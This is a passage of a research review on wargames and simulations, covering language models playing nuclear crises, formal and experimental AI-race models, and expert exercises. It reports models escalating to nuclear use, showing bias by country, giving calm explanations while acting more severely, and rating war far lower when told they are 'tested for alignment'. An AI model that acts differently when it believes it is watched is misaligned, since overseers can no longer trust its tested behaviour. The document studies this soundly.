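League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, changed the game instead of the model. In the first version, two nuclear powers had a border dispute, and the players could choose any move and had no set goal. They avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, League and Dawson gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear launches soon followed.

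There were only a few runs of each version. League and Dawson say their game differed from Payne's in both its free moves and its lack of goals, so they cannot tell which mattered. But in the third version, which kept the free moves, players still used nuclear weapons, so a menu of moves is not necessary for nuclear use. RAND's two games also differed in their players' goals, since the mathematicians' players competed for power while most of the social scientists' teams tried to act as their governments would.

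Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training text, which they think contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's result, though League and Dawson present theirs as an alternative. A model trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy might play peacefully until it is given something to win.

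Other games run with AI have been less extreme. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that nuclear use usually stayed limited and that stalemate or bargaining was more common than decisive victory. Its writer had reached similar conclusions in tabletop exercises with people. The agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the same person drew both sets of conclusions.

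Free choice of moves also brings back the problem of relying on a referee. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that when language models both play and referee, their wording determines both what a government attempts and what happens next in the simulation. The refereeing can itself cause escalation, and outsiders may find it hard to inspect. RAND's free-form game had a milder version of this weakness because the referees were the players' colleagues. Matlin would use such games only to look for faults in AI systems that influence decisions, and would keep them out of military planning unless there were an auditable case that they were safe.

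### The same question asked five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked language models for single decisions instead of running games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In the escalation scenarios, a model recommended one of five options to a nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

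Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its escalation answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. GPT-5.2 was in both this study and Payne's. Claude Sonnet 4 had reached 450 in 86 percent of Payne's games, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark.

| | Payne | League and Dawson | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
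| Moves | Menu of 30 | Free choice | Menu of 5 |
| Length | Up to 40 turns | Several turns | One decision |
| Aim | Hold more territory | None at first, later to settle the dispute on Red's terms | Advise a real state |
| Nuclear use | 95% of games | Only after Red received an aim | Under 2% of answers |

Some of the gap comes from counting games rather than decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or 31 separate decisions. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the scenarios and the way a crisis builds on itself over many turns.

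The benchmark's most useful result is that models often answered the same escalation prompt differently across runs. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the prompts, with agreement ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For 24 percent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

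The country being advised affected the models' answers more than added sentences about a threat to its survival and a possible nuclear strike. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 percent when they advised the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, and had no significant effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because governments have different nuclear policies. When advising China, for instance, some models cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

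In a small rerun that added "None of the above" to the options, models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. They rarely proposed anything entirely new and tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, such as diplomacy with force in reserve.

Scale AI's announcement *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not make nuclear decisions. Scale AI is part of the team building Thunderforge, according to Drinkall, so it has a commercial interest in how governments use such models.

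### Students and models in later rounds

Nobody put the benchmark's questions to people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026) is a newer comparison of models with human players, who were students instead of experts. Groups at American universities had played four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. Each group represented a government or organisation and, in every round, chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, received the same briefings and lists.

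In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases. In the second round, which the wildfire simulation did not have, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Picking at random from three to six options would give 17 to 33 percent, so second-round agreement was about what chance would produce.

Judging by the number of decisions, only one group of students probably played each government. If so, the study could not measure how often two groups playing the same government would have agreed, and a low score may partly reflect how hard it is to predict any group. Still, the score fell from the first round to the second. This is a warning for anyone who wants to use language models in place of people in long games, because a model can resemble people on the opening move and diverge from them as the crisis develops.

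The models' explanations were mostly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk, but their actions became significantly more severe in the second round. A reassuring explanation is therefore a poor guide to what a language-model player will do next.

### One added sentence

Small changes of wording can also change the result. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100. The scenario varied five factors, each either high or low: the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then did so again with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

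The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower ratings. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and support at home, rather than more weight to civilian deaths.

Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. But mentioning a game's purpose in the briefing may make the models play more calmly, so researchers cannot assume that a model advising a real government would be as calm. A similar doubt applies to the human players at RAND, who may have been careful partly because their colleagues were watching.

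The names of the countries can have a similar effect. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, ran an informal test in November 2026. A leader can save 1,000 civilians only by destroying a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States in 12 runs when playing China. The samples are small and come from a personal website, but the design is sound because only the names changed. A model with this habit, playing Red, would make America's opponents look far more restrained than the United States, whatever their real policies.

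Fitoussi did not find the same pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer, and found only a weaker form in Haiku 5.5. Drinkall had found similarly wide differences between models in 90 simulated conflicts, where LLaMA 3.1 attacked an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 attacked 0.90. Results for one model are therefore weak evidence about another. Lamparth and colleagues and Payne tested particular models from 2023 to 2025. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, and only rerunning the same games would show which behaviors remain.

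## Formal models and expert exercises in AI strategy research

Language models have played rival nuclear powers, and in a small rule-bound game they have also played rival AI developers. The game was about whether developers of advanced AI cut back on safety when they race one another, a question other researchers have studied with equations and with refereed exercises.

AI strategy researchers have little direct evidence, as was true for nuclear war. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well they work in the long run.

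### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), is the formal model that later work most often starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

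A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing a level just below 0.3. Its payoff would be almost 0.3, compared with 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, if it let the leader win, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, the second team has to go below 0.2 to win, for a payoff of just under 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake.

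In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity, e, with a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2, halving e from 0.5 to 0.25 raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60 percent to 20 percent.

This rule holds only when every team knows every other team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities:

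| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a strong reason to cut safety, while a team that knows nothing has less to gain from a small cut. Adding teams raises the chance of disaster here, but this depends on μ. When skill counts for far more than risk-taking (μ = 10) and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 0.75 percent to 0.04 percent, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among five is unlikely to be weak.

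The percentages are calculated from invented quantities, so they are only as reliable as Dalkey's 87 lost targets. The model is more useful for identifying the factors that matter, which are the gap, the enmity, the number of teams and what they know.

### Assumptions that change the answer

Later models differ most sharply from Armstrong and colleagues' model on the effects of information. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that when capabilities are revealed, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who discover that they are close may cut corners to win.

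In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to the other teams' choices. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that observe each other over time. Each firm develops until it decides to stop for good, and the more advanced firm's progress creates a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

Suppose another month of development would add 2 percent to a firm's future profits but carry a 3 percent chance of disaster. The firm should stop if its rival has stopped, but stopping achieves much less if the rival carries on, because the rival's progress still risks disaster and the firm loses ground. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow, so both stop once the risk outweighs the gain.

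If the news travels slowly enough, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. Disaster is also certain in every equilibrium if each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop, whatever it saw. Better monitoring does not always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of two leading AI developers. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks fit a game in which each side wants to stop only if the other does, although chief executives have reasons to sound willing in public.

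*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by the same economists, lets firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of that research. To illustrate their formulas with invented numbers, suppose profits grow 10 percent a year if both firms race and 5 percent if both keep level with safety research, and firms discount the future at 15 percent a year. Keeping level is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or ten years of current profits. Racing with a constant annual disaster risk h is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + h), which is about 14 years of current profits when h is 2 percent and under 8 when h is 8 percent.

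The two are equal when h is 5 percent. Below that, even firms that trusted each other completely would rather race. Above it, both would be better off holding back, but they may not manage to. Fudenberg and Koh found that, of racing and restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only restraint is when it is high. In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, as it did in Schelling's game of heads and tails. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them.

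Other models vary the structure of the market. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also slow firms down. A firm with much to gain from being first may deploy too early, but others may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments, in which case the industry deploys later than it would if firms maximised their joint profits.

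The conclusions of these models depend on the payoffs, as they did for nuclear war. RAND, where researchers developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s, recently announced a study in which the race to AGI between the United States and China could take that form. Each country would then do better by racing whatever the other did, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar payoff table to describe the case for racing, then disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing increases several risks, may bring less benefit than its supporters expect and makes the opponent more likely to race.

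In a model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), whether countries race can depend on one number, W. A country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, so W plays the same role as Armstrong's enmity. A country that pauses is completely safe, and one that races has a safety level of 0.85. To simplify, suppose that two countries are evenly matched and that racing alone guarantees victory. If both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2, while a country that races alone can expect 0.85. Pausing is the better reply to a pause when W is below 0.3. If W is 0.8, pausing together is worth only 0.6 to each country, so each would race.

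Most of these models have two players, usually identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, has two but acknowledges that the real race may have many. It also acknowledges that it takes the speed of learning about safety as given, although real developers can choose how much to invest in it. Firms in these models cannot steal a rival's work or bomb its data centre.

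### People and language models in one race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people as rival developers in a rule-bound game. In each round, each player secretly chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

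Only winners could be penalized for playing unsafely. A winner's chance of losing everything was the share of rounds it had played unsafely multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The temptation to develop unsafely is strong even at 90 percent. If both players choose safe development for nine rounds, each earns 59 points. If one switches to unsafe development for a single round, that player wins the whole prize but runs a 10 percent risk of losing everything, for an expected total of about 99 points. The other player, seeing this, has good reason to catch up.

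Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely under a maximum risk of 90 percent than under 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. People's appetite for risk, measured separately, did not significantly predict their choices either. In a further analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind tended to choose it more than players who were ahead. The effect of position is less certain than the paper's title suggests, because it was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis and the researchers looked for it only after their original predictions had failed.

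The researchers also built a formal model of the same game, in which strategies spread when they earn more. When players respond strongly to payoffs, the model predicts unsafe development in 99 percent of choices at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. The real players' behaviour showed no such collapse. The model came close to it only after the researchers fitted it with a lot of noise, so that payoffs hardly guided the choices of the model's players.

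In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game and compared 420 records of their play with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, the human players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
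| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano matched the people's average but played differently. The researchers sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. The people's records included all eleven, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fit none of them. All of Claude Opus 5's records fit two patterns, both of which began with mutual safe development.

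It is also unclear how well such models keep track of the race. In a separate test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with code letters, and changing the story around the game, also changed its play by up to 34 percentage points. This test does not show that the stronger models were confused, but Pham and colleagues treat all their results as exploratory and limited to the models, wording and settings they used.

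They also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when it led and 33 percent when it was last, which resembles the human pattern. When its instructions described it as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, to 63 percent when it led and 50 percent when it was last.

### Exercises with governments and companies

The expert exercises are closer to RAND's free-form game, and their players face more than a choice between safe and unsafe. Intelligence Rising, one such exercise, began in 2018 as unstructured role-playing and gained rules in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had eight to twelve players in four teams, which represented the United States, China and two technology companies. Each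 turn, a team divided its research effort among AI projects and took up to two policy actions that it devised itself, openly or in secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, sometimes with dice.

Companies in these games usually raced. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally, leaving it until the last moment or trying to get governments to pay for it. Players stole research in nearly every game. In quite a few, the side falling behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Agreements to slow down were rare, and when the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it was complying, usually at least one was cheating. Games went best when teams built trust early and agreed on strict verification.

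Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and gave the teams conditions for victory. The companies therefore raced partly because of the design, much as the mathematicians' table of hydrogen-bomb losses probably helped to produce war in their game. The players' lies and thefts are more informative because nobody had to lie or steal, although the game did provide cyber power and secret actions.

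The organisers acknowledge other limits. The three facilitators had helped design the game. They ran it, interpreted the players' actions and later described the patterns from memory and notes. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, and many already worked on AI or were training to. The paper reports what happened "often" or "usually" but gives no counts that an outsider could check.

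RAND's "Day After" AGI exercises are shorter and more uniform. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions in which ten to sixteen people play senior American officials advising the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players respond over two turns to a crisis written in advance, which develops once, between the turns. According to Girven, a member of the team, RAND had run 52 exercises with nine scenarios by October 2025. RAND now reports hundreds on its page about the games.

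*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the question of racing. China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then an American company asks for government help because it believes it has reached AGI. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

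Nobody plays China, so the exercise does not meet Schelling's requirement of two separate centres of decision. It can show how Americans argue about a race, but not whether China would understand or accept an American offer to slow down. RAND uses the exercises to collect the questions officials ask and the plans and abilities they wish they had. Smith and colleagues leave judgements about the best policies to later analysis, when each scenario has enough runs.

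The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. According to a teaching guide to *AI 2027*, there were about 25 exercises, and the scenario is a "best guess" whose endings are not recommendations. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a player's account of a later exercise, in which a facilitator from the team started from the scenario's pace of progress and let the group explore endings other than the two published ones. Because earlier exercises helped shape the scenario, which then set the starting point for later ones, any agreement between the exercises and the scenario is weak confirmation of either. An exercise that assumes this pace also can't test whether a race would go that fast.

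### Where the methods agree and conflict

The methods broadly agree that competition can push developers to take more risks, especially when they are close to a rival or behind one. In Armstrong's model, the winner takes more risks when its lead is narrow. In the experiment, people copied an opponent's unsafe choices and tended to take more risks when behind, and in Intelligence Rising the losing side sometimes turned to force. This agreement is limited evidence, because the equations, the point scores and the exercise's victory conditions all reward coming first. The methods disagree on the size of the effect, and none measured it in a real company.

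The conflict over information comes mainly from different assumptions about time. Knowing a rival's capability is dangerous if everyone then makes one final choice, but knowing that a rival has slowed down helps if firms can respond. Intelligence Rising offers rough support for the second point, since teams that could cheat in secret often did. More modeling or role-playing would not show whether real developers could see each other slow down, because that depends on monitoring.

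People often disagree about whether to race at all because they assign different payoffs to the outcomes. The RAND players who feared a Chinese victory more than a disaster behaved as if enmity in Armstrong's model were high, while those who feared a disaster more behaved as if it were low. The model shows what follows from each view, and the exercise shows that informed people hold both, but neither shows what Chinese or American leaders would value.

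The conflict in the experiment is different because the formal model and the players had the same rules, payoffs and risks. The strong-response version of the model still predicted a collapse in unsafe play that never happened. Since the payoffs were identical, the error lies in the assumption that players respond closely to them. But the players were competing for points, and only the winner could be hurt. Developers facing a disaster that would destroy them as well might calculate more carefully.

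The exercises also differ from the models in what a race includes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can reach a stable pause by watching each other, while players of Intelligence Rising stole research, secretly broke agreements and attacked the leader. A modeller could add theft or attack as a move and solve the game again to see whether the pause survives. Until someone does, the two results apply to different kinds of race.

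## How to settle a conflict between methods

RAND's two divisions argued about which Cold War game was more realistic, but nobody ran a test that could have settled the matter. Such a test has to establish whether the methods really disagree, and then what causes the disagreement. Six steps, in this order, would do that:

1. Check that the methods answer the same question.
2. List what each method assumes about payoffs, rules, players and referees.
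3. Change one assumption at a time and see whether the result changes.
4. Rerun the game with other players.
5. Compare the results with real cases.
6. Decide which uses each result can support.

The easiest steps come first. Recruiting fifty new players is pointless if the methods were used to answer different questions, or if one number in a table accounts for the whole difference.

### What the two games disagreed about

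The two Cold War games conflicted less than their endings suggest, because players in one competed to win while most teams in the other imitated real governments. A player trying to win may drop a hydrogen bomb when a Soviet specialist would expect Moscow to hold back. The player can be right about how to win and the specialist right about Moscow. We can still use both games to study whether people acting for nuclear-armed governments would cross the nuclear threshold, though neither division designed its game for that purpose.

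*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) gives game designers a checklist they can use for the list of assumptions. It defines a pathology as the reason a game fails to meet an objective that a game could have met, and it covers ten elements where pathologies can occur: objectives, scenario, database, models, rules and procedures, infrastructure, participants, analysis, culture and environment, and audience. Some of these are easy to miss in an argument about realism, such as infrastructure, which includes equipment like the chips that RAND's laboratory staff had objected to.

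Much of the list can be filled in for RAND, since Emery found printed instructions for both games. The largest gap is that nobody knows how seriously the players took the mathematicians' game.

### Where the comparison stalls

Changing one assumption at a time is easiest in formal theory. Dalkey changed only the payoffs in his model of nuclear war and got a different ending, so the difference could be traced to the payoffs. The RAND games can't be compared this way because they differed in at least seven features, from who played to what limited an attack. If each feature could take either division's form, there would be 2⁷, or 128, possible games. RAND played two of them, and those two differed in all seven features. Any of the seven, alone or in combination, could explain the different endings.

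Testing the features one by one would have taken a great deal of labor. Suppose half of all games go nuclear in one version and a tenth in another. Researchers would need about 20 games of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Testing the original game and seven variants, each with a single change, would therefore take 160 games. The last round of the social scientists' game took thirteen people a month, so at that rate the study would take about 170 person-years.

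Shorter games and paid volunteers reduce the cost. Language models reduce it much further, because a computer can run all eight versions thousands of times. Researchers could use the models to find the two or three changes with the largest effects, then test those with their limited supply of human players. But the models might leave out something that matters to people, such as having to face a colleague after destroying Moscow. Researchers would then discard the right explanation before testing it on people, much as analysts using the simplest of Dalkey's war models could discard a plan that a more detailed model would have favoured.

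### How much a few games can show

Rerunning a game with different players shows whether the result depended on who played. It also gives some idea of how often the result occurs, though RAND's evidence on that is very thin.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the four rounds of the social scientists' game. If every round had an even chance of nuclear use, four rounds in a row without it would still happen one time in sixteen. If the chance in each round is p, the chance of four rounds without nuclear use is (1 − p)⁴. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p only if it would produce the observed result less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05 gives p = 0.53, so at 95 percent confidence RAND's result is compatible with a chance of nuclear use as high as 53 percent per round.

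This calculation assumes the rounds were independent, but they were not, because they shared players. If the four rounds provided only as much information as two independent ones, the limit would rise to 78 percent.

Pauly's later count, two games with nuclear use out of 26, gives a narrower range of roughly 1 to 25 percent. A true rate of 25 percent would produce two or fewer nuclear games in 26 between 2 and 3 percent of the time, and a true rate of 1 percent would produce two or more about equally rarely. Again, the games were not independent, because they drew on the same small group of officials and organisers. They also differed in how much they tempted players to use nuclear weapons, so the rate is an average over whatever crises the designers chose.

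Nobody can calculate how often the mathematicians' game went nuclear, because Emery does not say how many times it was played. Suppose they played five games and three went nuclear. If the two divisions' games were equally dangerous, all three nuclear endings would fall on the mathematicians' side about 12 percent of the time. With four nuclear endings out of five, the figure is 4 percent. The difference between the games may well be real, but one fewer nuclear ending could make it look like chance.

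Counting results across games has another weakness. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) imagines two naval games in which several ships of the same class sink. In one game, the umpires sank them on purpose to see how the command system handled reports of losses, so the repeated sinkings are weaker evidence that the class is vulnerable than they appear. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, concluded that people can combine what they learn from different games but should not attach weight to how often something happened.

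Counting how often players use nuclear weapons can lead to the same mistake. On the first day of SIGMA II-64, a Pentagon crisis game about Vietnam, the referees blocked any American use of nuclear weapons, so the lack of nuclear use that day is not evidence of the players' restraint. Still, Rubel's warning applies mainly to games built for different purposes. He accepts statistics from simple games that researchers run many times in the same form, which would include experiments such as SIGNAL.

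Language models can play as many games as researchers want, but extra runs only show more precisely what one model does with one briefing. If a model uses a nuclear weapon in 5 of 100 runs, the 95 percent range for its true rate is about 2 to 11 percent. If it does so in 500 of 10,000 runs, the range narrows to between 4.6 and 5.4 percent. If human experts would use the weapon in 20 percent of games, both results are about 15 points too low as estimates of the human rate, and only games with people can reveal the gap. Even for the same model, a change of wording may move the rate outside the narrow range, as Chupilkin's test showed.

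### What specialists think games can establish

Rubel compared wargames with the calculations for a bridge. An engineer with accepted formulas, accurate measurements and good materials can be very confident of the answer. A pollster can be less confident, and the advice of game theory depends on how freely the opponent can choose. The results of a wargame depend on still more, because many factors affect a war, including some the game leaves out. Rubel called the knowledge a game produces "indicative". At best, it shows what could happen and which causes might have which effects.

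Rubel also thought that the two kinds of game deserve different treatment. The result of a rule-bound game follows from the players' decisions, the rules and sometimes dice, so an analyst can work back from the result to its causes. This is worth doing only if the rules represent the world well, and RAND's social scientists denied that the mathematicians' rules did. In a free-form game, referees sometimes need the game to reach a particular situation by a particular time, so they work out what must have happened to produce it. Rubel considered such games good for finding defects in plans but no use for seeing "who would win". On this view, an analyst can trace the causes of the nuclear endings in the mathematicians' game, but one of those causes may be the game's table of losses.

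Chance can also make a wargame's result misleading. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small Red force destroyed a larger Blue fleet because Red rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The probability of that is 0.2⁵, or about three in ten thousand. Analysts would recognize the result as a fluke if they played the game a thousand times, but most wargames are played only once.

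Rubel expected players to be more aggressive than real commanders because no lives are at stake, no subordinates protest, and players do not have to live with the aftermath. In Cold War games, American players often lost groups of landing ships because they had left them exposed. This can be compatible with the caution that Davison and Pauly found, because Rubel was mostly describing officers who direct forces in a war that has already begun, while RAND's social scientists and the players Pauly studied were deciding for governments whether to begin or widen one. Players in the same game could be reckless as admirals and unusually careful as presidents.

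Critics object that nobody can validate a game about a war that has not happened. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, a RAND paper on forecasting international relations, replied that strict validation is inappropriate. He thought a game could show which events matter, how they might interact and what range of outcomes is plausible, but could not single out the most likely outcome, with its exact time and size. He distinguished forecasting, which aims at accuracy, from contingency planning, which prepares for events that may never happen.

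The reply holds as long as people use a game only to explore what might happen. Anyone who cites four peaceful rounds as a reason to expect restraint from real leaders is making a forecast, and the objection fully applies. Brewer saw this problem himself. He complained that there was no theory of gaming and no serious scholarship on the limits of the knowledge it produces, and he proposed comparing past games with actual events.

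Rubel replies that knowledge is valid if it corresponds to the world well enough to help solve problems. This standard is still hard to apply, because it requires showing that players made better decisions than they would have made without playing.

Some of what happens in a game is real, such as one team misunderstanding an order from another. Rubel gives the example of a state emergency agency that learned in a homeland-security game that it had to ask formally for federal help in a disaster, which could be checked without a real disaster. The misread warnings that Schelling valued are real in the same way. A decision to launch a missile in a game is weaker evidence, because nobody actually launches anything.

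Experimental design also answers part of the objection. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) treat games as a way to study rare events on which other evidence is scarce, and discuss how to handle recruitment, bias and the limits on generalising from results. If researchers randomly assign players to two versions of a game that differ in one feature, they can establish that the feature caused a difference in the results, even if the game is a poor copy of the world. They still would not know whether the feature would have the same effect on a president.

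Some practitioners define validity without comparing the game with the world. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the report of a working group of experienced wargamers, defines a game as valid if the sponsor's objectives are suited to gaming and drive the design, the play follows the design, the reporting is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. The report calls this definition necessary but insufficient. The last condition is odd, because a sponsor can reject a game for giving the right answer, as the SIGMA games show.

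### The SIGMA games and the war in Vietnam

No government has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis since 1945, which is consistent with the social scientists' peaceful rounds but equally consistent with a rule that nobody ever strikes. Even if historians counted twenty serious nuclear crises and treated them as independent, the calculation used above would still leave an upper limit of about 14 percent on the risk in each.

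Vietnam is a better comparison because the Pentagon played a series of crisis games about it, code-named SIGMA, between 1962 and 1967, and their results can be compared with what happened in the war. SIGMA I-64 ran from 6 to 9 April 1964. According to the Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* record, it had three teams of about fifteen players, two moves and free refereeing. The players were working-level officers and officials, and the main question was whether American air strikes on North Vietnam could keep South Vietnam from collapsing.

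Harold Ford, a CIA officer who was present, describes the end of the game in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. North Vietnam had taken heavy punishment from the air and was still increasing its military pressure in the South. The United States could either expand the war, at the risk of bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, furiously charged that somebody had rigged the game. The game's director wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment that South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids. That claim did not cover American bombing, although the game suggested that it would fail too.

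More senior officials played SIGMA II-64 in September, including LeMay and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. The American side destroyed every target on its original list, but the North fought on. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the games kept predicting a costly quagmire, with severe political effects at home and abroad, despite changes in the scenario, rules and players. The report on the first game, in 1962, had warned that American troops sent into such a situation "will be there for some time".

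The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in early 1965 and sent combat troops to South Vietnam. Hanoi did not give way, American forces stayed for eight years, and North Vietnam won the war in 1975.

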